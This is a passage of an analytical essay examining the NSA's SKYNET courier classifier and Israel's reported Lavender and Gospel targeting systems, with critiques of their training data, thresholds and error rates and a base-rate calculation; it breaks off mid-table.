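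In a second presentation, dated 5 June 2012, NSA analysts asked whether they could take "a handful of courier selectors" and find others that behaved similarly. A selector is an identifier such as a phone number. The analysts searched about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan but nowhere outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They chose not to use contact chaining. Instead, they described each selector by 80 features of its calls and travel and compared it with seven known courier selectors, each a phone number paired with a SIM card.

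They first averaged the known couriers' features into a typical profile and scored every other phone by how closely it matched. Early experiments had error rates of 10–20%. The method did much worse when the comparison group was limited to phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. The early comparison group probably made the task too easy, because a courier is easier to distinguish from a foreign visitor than from a Pakistani trader.

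The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone makes more than two calls a day and whether it connects to more than five towers. The computer selects the questions that best separate the known couriers from everyone else in its training data. Each tree is built from a different random portion of the data, so the questions differ from tree to tree. A phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's.

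To test the forest, the analysts left out each of the seven courier selectors in turn, trained the forest on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen selectors, and checked how highly it scored the one left out. They assumed none of the random selectors belonged to a courier, which was probably true of nearly all of them, though nobody had checked.

The NSA reported these results:

| Method | Training examples | False positive rate at a 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Already under surveillance in top 500 | Already under surveillance in top 100 |
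|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Typical profile, all features | Known couriers | 20% | 1/18,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Typical profile, outgoing features | Known couriers | 43% | 1/27,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Random forest, outgoing features | Known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, outgoing features | Known couriers and phones from "courier" reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

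The forest was clearly better than guessing, but its low false positive rates apply only if it is allowed to miss half the couriers, and even a rate of 0.008% would flag thousands of phones in a pool of 55 million. The rates also rest on only seven couriers. Because the forest has to catch only half of them, each rate depends mainly on how highly it scored the middle-ranked courier. A rate of 0.18% means about 180 of 100,000 random phones scored at least as high as that courier, and 0.008% means about eight did. A better score for one or two courier phones could account for most of the improvement.

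The forest with more training data did worse on another measure, mean reciprocal rank, which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This is the average of 1 divided by each courier's rank, so a courier who ranks first contributes 1 and one who ranks tenth contributes 1/10. A few high ranks can account for most of the average, so neither figure means that a typical courier ranked near the top ten. If the average covers all seven couriers, one in second place and another in fifth would be enough to produce 1/9.9, even if the other five ranked in the thousands.

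The last two columns come from the full search of 55 million selectors. The top 500 included 21 phones already under surveillance, when chance would produce fewer than one, and the analysts concluded that they were "on the right track". The result shows that the forest had found something that interested the agency, but a phone under surveillance doesn't necessarily belong to a courier. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency, and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The agency was not already watching the other 479 phones, and nobody has published what it learned about them.

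The additional training examples were also less reliable than the original seven. Analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers they found, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number can appear in such a report without belonging to a courier. Because analysts selected these examples by their travel, the random forest was partly learning which journeys analysts found interesting.

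### Patrick Ball's criticism

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test in Ars Technica in 2016. He argued that the NSA had too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that if it had used the same records for both, its assessment of the model was worthless. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also quoted the latter remark. Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

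The objection about reusing records is only partly right, because the analysts removed each courier selector before testing the forest on it, which is a standard precaution. They may still have tested it on the same 100,000 random selectors they trained it on, though the slides do not show whether they did. If they did, the forest had already learned to label those phones as innocent, and the reported false positive rate would be too low. There is also no sign that the agency tested the system on new data, as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) observed.

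Ball's complaint about the number of cases is stronger. If a feature divides the population in half, such as making more calls than the average person, six people chosen at random will all fall on the same side about one time in 32. With 80 unrelated features of this kind, they would agree on two or three by chance, on average, and a forest trained on six couriers can use these coincidences as if they were signs of being a courier. Removing one courier at a time would expose some of these errors, but with only seven cases the result would still be very uncertain.

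The slides refer to seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards, so there may have been fewer than seven couriers, although news reports described "seven known terrorists". If one man used two of the pairs, the random forest could have trained on one and been tested on the other. That test would reveal little about whether it could find someone it hadn't trained on. These were also couriers the NSA had managed to identify, and more careful couriers may behave differently.

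### The case of Ahmad Zaidan

One slide shows a photograph of Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA analysts labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. They said he was probably the user of the highest-scoring selector "that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore". Ars Technica reported that he was the highest-rated target in the programme, but the slide supports that claim only for people who had visited both cities.

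Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. He had interviewed bin Laden and received several of his taped messages, and his work involved travelling to meet militants. The Committee to Protect Journalists objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism (CPJ, 2015). Files from bin Laden's compound also suggest that al-Qaeda regarded Zaidan as a journalist. The Intercept reported that in one letter bin Laden discussed how to influence a documentary Zaidan was planning without getting involved in its details, and that in another he worried the Americans might be tracking Zaidan to find the people he met.

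The accusation of membership probably didn't come from SKYNET. The slide listed Zaidan's number in an existing US database of terrorism suspects, so the government seems to have already had a file on him. The presentation includes no evidence for the accusation, and US officials declined to explain it. But the analysts presented him as an example of the system's results rather than treating his high score as a reason to doubt it.

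Martin Robbins, writing in The Guardian, argued that SKYNET was right to flag Zaidan because it did what its designers had asked. He pointed out that the NSA had asked it to find people who behaved like couriers, rather than to find terrorists in general, and that Zaidan travelled to meet al-Qaeda members and carried their messages to the public. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* set his reply beside Ball's criticism.

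Robbins is right that Zaidan was a relevant result if the aim was to find people whose movements might lead to al-Qaeda's leaders, whether or not it is acceptable to spy on journalists. But the same result would be a serious error if the aim was to find members of al-Qaeda. The data showed at most that he behaved like a courier, not that he worked for al-Qaeda, since a journalist and a courier can make the same journeys and meet the same people for different reasons. Even working as a courier would not automatically make him a lawful target. Under the ICRC's test, he would also need to have a continuous combat function, which none of the 80 features measured directly.

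More accurate software would not necessarily solve this problem. A perfect detector of courier-like travel would still flag Zaidan, perhaps with an even higher score. Telling him apart from a courier requires different evidence, such as what he carried, who asked him to carry it and what he did with it afterwards. Much of that evidence was publicly available in his television reports.

### Whether SKYNET led to any strike

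No public evidence connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike. Ars Technica suggested that the programme might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people and contributed to some of their deaths. The article relied partly on a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata". The Intercept reported that other documents leaked by Snowden indicate that the United States often used metadata to help identify drone targets, but this doesn't establish that SKYNET scores were involved.

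There are reasons to doubt that it was. The analysts called their results preliminary. In the NSA's other presentation, courier models are one of several tools, and a human analyst evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. Robbins added that killing couriers would make little sense when the agency wanted to follow them. Still, a list made for surveillance can later be used for strikes, and the slides cover nothing after 2012.

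Zaidan sued the US government, claiming that SKYNET had put him on a list of people the government was prepared to kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that he was on a SKYNET list but called the inference that he was also on a kill list "mere speculation". He had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list. The court dismissed his claims for lack of standing because he had not plausibly shown an injury that would entitle him to sue.

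The ruling was about what Zaidan could allege and did not decide whether SKYNET played a part in strikes. Secrecy made his claim speculative and prevented him from strengthening it. The judge let a second journalist's claim proceed because the journalist described five near misses in Syria. Klehm (2021) reported in *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing* that an appeals court dismissed that case too, for lack of standing.

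### From a phone to a person

SKYNET scored selectors, although Ars Technica wrote of 55 million people. Somebody still has to work out who uses each phone, and can get this wrong even when the score is right. A phone leaves at least three identifiers in the records: its number, the identity of its SIM card and the serial number of the handset. A woman may separate them by putting her SIM card in her brother's handset. A family may also share one phone, and someone who buys a used handset may be linked to the previous owner's records.

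The phone repairer is especially likely to be mistaken for an associate. If a fighter brings in a broken handset and the repairer tests it with his own SIM card, the records show both men's SIMs in the same device, which software may treat as two associates sharing a phone. As a standard step, the NSA checked selectors for "handset sharing behavior" and then repeated the analysis on any selectors this turned up, which could lead to the repairer's other customers.

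When a suspect gets a new phone, analysts look for a new number in touch with the same people as the old one, according to the National Academies. This works because most people keep their friends when they change phones. But it can pick out the wrong person, such as a son who takes over his father's business and calls the same suppliers.

Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, particularly in a conflict zone, where people may suddenly have to change numbers or devices. In Gaza, damage to the phone network and the loss of electricity also made location data less accurate.

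Even when the right person is carrying the phone, a cell tower record gives only a rough location, because the phone could be anywhere in the area the tower serves. According to the NSA study, many tools used the central point of that area as the phone's location. Two people standing side by side can connect to different towers if they use different networks, while two people at opposite ends of one tower's area appear to be together. One tool in the study used squares a kilometre wide and periods of 15 minutes. That might help to show that two people could have met, but not which house one of them is in. Human Rights Watch considers neither tower data nor a phone's own GPS accurate enough by itself for a precision attack.

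These errors add to any error in the score. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a phone's usual user is a fighter, a 90% chance that he is carrying it now, and a 90% chance that it is in the building the force plans to hit. If the three are independent, the chance that the fighter is in the building is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A force that required 90% certainty would fall short of its standard overall, even though each step met it.

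## Scoring a whole population: the reported Lavender system

An intelligence agency can usually name some members of an armed group, but it can rarely prove that a particular resident is not one. Most classifiers need examples of both members and non-members. Positive-unlabelled learning instead trains a classifier on some known members and a large population whose status is unknown. In a February 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that works this way. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

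### How the method works

Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that medical records list only the diseases doctors have diagnosed, so a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Similarly, a man who is not on an agency's list of militants may be a militant nobody has noticed.

Let x stand for everything the agency has recorded about a person, such as his contacts and movements. Let y = 1 if he is a member of the armed group, and s = 1 if the agency has labelled him a member. The software can learn P(s=1|x), the probability that the agency has labelled someone with record x a member, but officers want to know P(y=1|x), the probability that he is one.

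If the agency labels only real members, then everyone on the list is a member whom the agency has found:

P(s=1|x) = P(s=1|y=1, x) × P(y=1|x)

Now suppose the agency was equally likely to find every member, whatever his record looks like. The first factor is then a constant, c = P(s=1|y=1), which is the share of all members on the list, and

**P(s=1|x) = c · P(y=1|x)**

Dividing the probability that someone is on the list by c, the share of members the agency has found, gives the probability that they are a member. If the agency has found a quarter of the members, and 10% of people with a certain calling pattern are on its list, then 40% of people with that pattern are members. Among those not yet on the list, 33% are members, because removing the 10 known members from every 100 people leaves 30 members among 90.

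Bekker and Davis call the assumption behind this formula "selected completely at random", and most methods in the field depend on it. When it holds, the ranking is right even if nobody knows c. A force that only wanted the 100 most suspicious people could pick them without knowing c, but it would need c to estimate how many of them were members.

Estimating c is difficult because it equals the number of labelled members divided by the number of all members, and the agency has to guess the second number. If the agency thinks the group is twice its real size, its estimate of c is half what it should be and every probability doubles. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes an alternative from Elkan and Noto (2008), who average the software's output over the known members. This requires the known members to be representative and their records to leave almost no doubt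 that they are members. If people with such records are on average only 50% likely to be members, the method estimates c at 12.5% instead of 25%, and the 40% in the example becomes 80%.

### When the known members are not typical

Agencies find members through intercepted calls, captured documents and informants, none of which produces a random sample. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that labelled cases may be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obvious. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives the commercial example of customer ratings, which tend to come from the most active customers. Similarly, a fighter who talks on the phone a lot is more likely to be identified as a member.

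In this invented case, the agency has labelled half of the members who call often but only one in 20 of those who avoid phones:

| | Frequent callers | People who avoid phones |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual members | 200 | 500 |
| Members on the agency's list | 100 | 25 |
| Share of people on the list | 10% | 2.5% |
| Estimated probability of membership (c = 125/700) | 56% | 14% |
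| True probability of membership | 20% | 50% |

The software wrongly ranks the frequent callers, four-fifths of whom are civilians, far above a group in which half are fighters. Searching a larger population would not help, because the same bias would produce the same percentages.

Statisticians can correct for this bias if it depends only on features in the data and they know how it depends on them. Bekker and Davis also show that the ranking is still correct if the members who are hardest to find are those who look most like civilians, although the probabilities will be wrong. But *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that modelling becomes impossible when labelling depends on variables missing from the data. Whether a captured fighter knew a man's name is one such variable.

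### When the labels include civilians

The formula also assumes that everyone on the list is a member. Jain, White and Radivojac developed a method for lists that contain mistakes (*Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, 2016). Their method assumes that the people listed by mistake are a random sample of all non-members, which is unlikely when the mistakes come from a loose definition of membership.

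Suppose a town has 4,000 fighters and 400 rescue workers, and each group has a calling pattern that nobody else shares. The agency has listed 800 of the fighters as labelled examples in the training data, and somebody adds 200 of the rescue workers to the same list. The list then includes 20% of the people with the fighters' pattern and 50% of those with the rescue workers' pattern. The software will therefore rank the 200 remaining rescue workers above the 3,200 remaining fighters. If the agency tests the software against its own labels, it will count this ranking as a success.

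Testing against known civilians could expose the problem. According to *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025), many of these algorithms rely on a validation set that includes confirmed non-members. But whoever chooses that set will leave out rescue workers if they think rescue workers are militants.

Human Rights Watch says the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when applied to a large population. This is a fair criticism of using the method on a population at war, where nobody can check whether its assumptions hold, though it is too harsh on the mathematics, which works when those assumptions do hold.

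### What six officers said about Lavender

Most of what the public knows about how the Israeli military used Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting tools described the system. The military disputes much of their account.

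According to the officers, the policy came before the software. In earlier wars, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and analysts spent a long time building a case against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank, as a target who could be bombed at home. That meant tens of thousands of people, too many for analysts to investigate individually. A senior officer identified as B. said Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior members before the war and did not know who they were.

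If B. is right, the known members were probably not a random sample. The software had to find junior fighters by their resemblance to people the agency had reason to track, many of them presumably more senior. The 2023 lecture reported a success from the May 2021 fighting in Gaza, but that involved finding commanders of missile squads, so it is weak evidence that the tool could find ordinary fighters.

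Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He warned this would make the software pick out civilians who communicated in similar ways, as in the rescue worker example. Other officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a militant's old phone.

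About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then gave sweeping approval for officers to use Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. But affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it applies only to people who scored above the threshold used at the time.

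That threshold changed, and the number of people nominated changed with it. B. said that the system nominated 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". On days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. "They really shouted at us," he said of the pressure to find more. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay in +972, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of similar pressure among Israel's leaders. Two days into the war, the military's chief of staff reportedly told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

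A shortage of targets is a bad reason to lower the threshold, because it doesn't change the harm of killing a civilian or of sparing a fighter.

### The 20-second check

The officers said the only identity check before a strike on a suspected junior militant was whether the target was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women members, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had probably made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and got through dozens a day. He said he added "zero" value and merely stamped the software's choices.

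This check could not protect civilian men. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, who was then bombed at home with his family. Another source said the software also marked some minors.

Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said that checking was worth an officer's time only for senior commanders, and that the army should accept the software's margin of error for junior militants. But if a junior militant poses less danger, sparing him does less harm, so an attacker needs to be more certain before striking him. With the earlier nine-to-one weights, halving the harm of sparing him raises the threshold from 90% to about 95%.

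### "Where's Daddy?" and the civilian allowance

An aircrew needs a location to strike, which a name and a score do not provide. The officers said that a tool called "Where's Daddy?" tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home. They said the military preferred to strike people at home because its surveillance systems could easily link each person to a house.

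The tracking list reportedly began with several thousand names, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. It later included everyone Lavender had marked. One source said he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. They said it sometimes accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. B. recalled that the allowance for junior operatives fell from 15 to five, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home, and then went up again. Abraham contrasts this with the US campaign against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said that the allowance for a low-level commander was typically zero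 and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

Better software would not have solved this problem. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Even if the militant's score is right, nobody had nominated ten of the 11 people killed. By the earlier formula, a force that accepts 15 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter is acting as if leaving him alive would do at least as much harm as killing 15 civilians.

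The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One, called E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that the sweeping approval came about two weeks into the war, and that the rest of Lavender's names went into the tracking system a few weeks later. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in large numbers. We don't know how many people the army killed because of their Lavender scores. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people nominated, some of whom may never have been attacked.

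### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, nominates buildings and other structures. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, lists its targets as tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock residents into pressuring Hamas.

Software can sometimes recognise military structures by their appearance. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation described an algorithm that searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. The tools reportedly cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day.

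The line between the two systems is less clear for homes. The Post reported that estimates from various algorithms fed into the Gospel. A family home has no military function visible by satellite. If the military targets it because of who lives there, the justification for bombing it can be no stronger than the evidence against the resident.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must independently verify that every target meets the legal definition.

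The military also denied having a fixed civilian allowance. It said its procedures require it to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It added that most of its munitions are precision-guided, that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, and that its aircraft can drop them accurately. It accused Hamas of fighting from homes, hospitals, mosques and schools and using civilians as human shields. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

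A longer IDF explanation (2024, last updated October 2026) sets out the procedure. An analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Being in the Lavender database cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. The military says it regularly updates and verifies the data, and that the tools make analysts more precise and less prone to error.

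Some of the military's explanation is compatible with the officers' testimony. The officers never said that Lavender launched attacks, and *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. Much of the explanation describes what the rules require, such as that analysts examine every name. This does not show that analysts followed the rules, and the officers were describing what they did in practice.

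Two contradictions remain. The officers said that the civilian allowance applied to all junior suspects, while the military says that it assesses each strike separately. The military's denial about prediction also conflicts with the 2023 lecture, in which the Unit 8200 commander described rating people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, while stressing that people make the final decisions. He may have been describing a different tool, but the military's denial was not limited to Lavender. Both statements could be true if the military had stopped using that tool, or if it does not consider such a rating a prediction, but it has offered neither explanation.

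### Did reviewers really have only seconds?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) question the 20-second account in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, their study of how far West Point cadets trust AI advice. Citing the Post investigation, they write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted.

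The Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems, reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, officers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. At the outset of the war, the military reduced this to one. But a soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that "they sometimes cut all the work" and that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

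The Post's reporting therefore shows that 20 seconds was not the normal review time for every target, but it also supports the claim that some targets got little more than a check of their sex. B. had described only junior suspects and said that a separate assessment of civilian harm followed. Kahn and colleagues are right that people set the standards, and the officers who spoke to +972 described commanders approving the lists and officers lowering the threshold. That makes the commanders more responsible for the errors without making the errors less likely.

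### Which claims have independent support

The claims about how the tool works have better support than the claims about how the army used it:

| Claim | Support beyond the six officers |
|---|---|
| Software scores people by their similarity to known militants, and officers set a threshold | The 2023 lecture, Human Rights Watch's analysis; three people told the Post about the scores |
| Sharing a chat group with a militant or often changing phones or addresses raises suspicion | Yossi Sariel's 2021 book; people who spoke to the Post |
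| A tool alerts officers when a target enters a location such as his home | Human Rights Watch confirmed a tool with this function |
| For some targets, the only check was that they were male | One person who spoke to the Post |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior operative | Soldiers' testimony to the group Breaking the Silence, and New York Times reporting, both cited by the Post |
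| The training data included civil defence workers | Officers' testimony only |
| A check of several hundred names found 90% accuracy | Officers' testimony only |
| The system nominated up to 37,000 people, and the threshold fell on days without targets | Officers' testimony only |

Sariel's book on how to build a "target machine" shows what he wanted rather than what the army did in 2023. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used any of these tools. Reporters may also have relied on some of the same unnamed sources. The Post notes that describing Israeli military technology without government approval is a crime, so sources have good reason to stay anonymous.

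In *Kill Lists*, published in the London Review of Books in September 2024, intelligence veterans confirmed that the military had widely used Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?". One reservist said that his surveillance unit became a targeting unit when the war began, and that the people it had been watching, many with no role in Hamas's military operations, came to be seen as viable targets. He said his superiors "wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards", though he did not describe a change in Lavender's threshold.

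*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in 2024 by the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that outsiders cannot settle the remaining questions without access to the systems. Sylvia (2025) wrote that the military had still not granted that access.

### Reporting since 2025

The newer work has added more argument and testimony than technical evidence. Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international law researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they explained why they believe using such software leads to systematic violations of international law. They also identified positive-unlabelled learning as Lavender's method, but their account of its data came from earlier journalism. Soldiers describe the army's targeting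 methods in *Naza*, a documentary that won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 investigation, co-directed the film, so it is not fully independent of his earlier reporting.

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been training a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, on Arabic phone calls and text messages it had intercepted from Palestinians. The unit wanted a tool that could answer questions about people under surveillance. It was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the model had gone into use.

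Such a model could improve on scoring people by their contacts, but only if it interpreted their words correctly. The Post reported that Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and that Unit 8200's earlier software could not tell when people meant actual watermelons. An internal audit found that some of the unit's Arabic tools misinterpreted important slang. A human who knew the language and the neighbourhood could catch some of these mistakes, but according to the Post, Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists as it reorganised around engineers.

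## Error rates and base rates

The published error figures for SKYNET and Lavender measure different things. SKYNET's 0.18% and 0.008% are false positive rates, the share of people who are not couriers that it wrongly flagged. Lavender's 90% is its precision, the share of the people it nominated who were correctly identified. Converting one measure into the other requires the base rate. Two systems with almost the same false positive rate can be right about 90% of the people they nominate in one population and 0.5% in another, because the base rates differ.

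### Bayes' rule

Suppose a system scores N people. Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate. There are bN valid targets, and the system nominates a share 1 − m of them, which gives (1 − m)bN correct names. There are (1 − b)N other people, and the system nominates a share f of them, which adds f(1 − b)N wrong names. Precision is the number of correct names divided by the number of all names, and N cancels out:

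**precision = (1 − m)b / [(1 − m)b + f(1 − b)]**

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In the earlier example of a town of 1,000 people, b was 2%, m was 20% and f was 5%. The formula gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%, which matches the count in the table.

The effect of the base rate is easier to see in a ratio of correct names to wrong ones:

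**correct / wrong = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − m) / f]**

The town has 20 valid targets among its 1,000 residents. The software nominates 80% of valid targets and 5% of everyone else. It is therefore 16 times as likely to nominate a valid target as another resident, but it still produces 49 wrong names and 16 correct ones. If the town had only two valid targets, the same software would produce about 50 wrong names and fewer than two correct ones, so about 3% of its nominations would be correct.

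Overlooking the base rate is a common mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)*, a 2016 article in *The Reasoner*, compares SKYNET to the textbook example of a 99% accurate HIV test given to people chosen at random. If one person in 1,000 has the virus, testing 100,000 people finds 99 of the 100 who are infected and gives false positives to 999 others, so a positive result is right only 9% of the time. The security technologist Bruce Schneier did a similar calculation for software that searches for terrorist plots, assuming about ten real plots a year. Even software that was 99.9999% accurate about innocent events would give the police 2,750 false alarms a day, or about 100,000 for each real plot.

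### SKYNET's false positives

At a false positive rate of 0.18%, the software would wrongly flag about 99,000 of the 55 million phones the NSA searched, and at 0.008% it would wrongly flag about 4,400. Precision, the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers, also depends on how many couriers were in the search, which nobody has published. Suppose there were 1,000, or one in 55,000, and the software found half of them. Precision would then be 0.5% at the higher false positive rate (500 of 99,500 flagged phones) and about 10% at the lower one (500 of 4,900).

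The assumption of 1,000 matters a lot:

| Couriers among 55 million phones (assumed) | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

Several news outlets got these sums wrong. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, the Ars Technica article that quoted Patrick Ball, correctly calculated 99,000 for the higher rate. For the lower rate, 0.008%, they used Pakistan's whole population of about 192 million instead of the 55 million phones the NSA had searched, and got 15,000. SiliconANGLE (2016) gave 99,000 for the lower rate, which is more than 20 times too high.

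TechRaptor first reported that the software would wrongly identify thousands of people, then withdrew the claim after a reader objected. It said in its correction that the false positive rate applies to the people the software flags, not to the whole population. The correction is wrong, because the NSA measured the rate on random phones that it assumed were innocent. Precision would be 99.8% if 0.18% were the share of flagged phones that were innocent, but with the rate as the NSA measured it and 1,000 couriers, it would be 0.5%.

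As TechRaptor pointed out, nobody outside the agency knows how many people the NSA actually flagged. The agency would get 99,000 if it nominated every phone above the threshold used in the test, but no document shows that it did. In the full search, the analysts looked at the top 100 and top 500 phones. The Reasoner accuses the agency of the base-rate fallacy but concedes that the slides may be only part of the story. The charge is probably unfair to the analysts, because checking the top of the list in the full population is a sensible way to avoid the fallacy. Anyone who hears "0.008%" and concludes that a flagged person is almost certainly a courier does commit it.

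George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, pointed out to Grothoff and Porup that the agency could also improve precision by scoring only phones within two hops of known suspects, which would raise the base rate. Suppose this smaller pool has 500,000 phones and includes 600 of the 1,000 couriers. With the same error rates, the software would flag 300 couriers and about 900 other people, raising precision from 0.5% to 25%. However, the agency would never score the other 400 couriers. The false positive rate might also rise, because the relatives, customers and journalists around a suspect live more like couriers than a random Pakistani does. If it rose to 1%, precision would fall below 6%.

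### Rates measured on seven couriers

These calculations all assume the NSA's error rates are correct, but the threshold behind those rates was roughly the median score of seven courier phones. Even if the seven were a random sample of all couriers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of couriers above that score would run from about 18% to 82%. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value in 95% of samples. Out of 1,000 couriers, the software might find anywhere from 180 to 820, and at the lower false positive rate its precision might be anywhere from 4% to 16%.

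The false positive rate is uncertain too, because 0.008% is only about eight of the 100,000 random phones. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.016%, or between 1,900 and 8,700 innocent phones in the full search. A different set of seven couriers would probably also have changed the threshold, which would have changed the rate by an amount that nobody can estimate from these data.

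Grothoff and Porup also suggest that the couriers may have stood out too easily, because the known couriers came from one connected group, while picking 100,000 phones at random from 55 million breaks up ordinary people's networks. This would matter if the software used links between the phones in the sample. It matters much less for a feature such as the number of cell towers a phone used, which doesn't depend on whether the owner's friends are in the sample. But couriers from one group may share habits that other couriers lack, and Ball warned that the software would overlook anyone who differed from its training examples. In that case, the true miss rate could be outside the wide range above.

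With 1,000 couriers, precision stays low across these ranges. They are too wide to show how much the extra training data helped.

### The same error rate in Gaza

For Lavender, the calculation runs the other way. If 90% of 37,000 names were right, 3,700 were wrong. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, of whom roughly 2.26 million were not the people the software was looking for, so the false positive rate was about 0.16%. The two inputs come from officers' testimony and may describe different thresholds, and the military told Abraham that no such kill list existed. The comparison is still useful as arithmetic:

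| | SKYNET at its higher rate | Lavender as officers described it |
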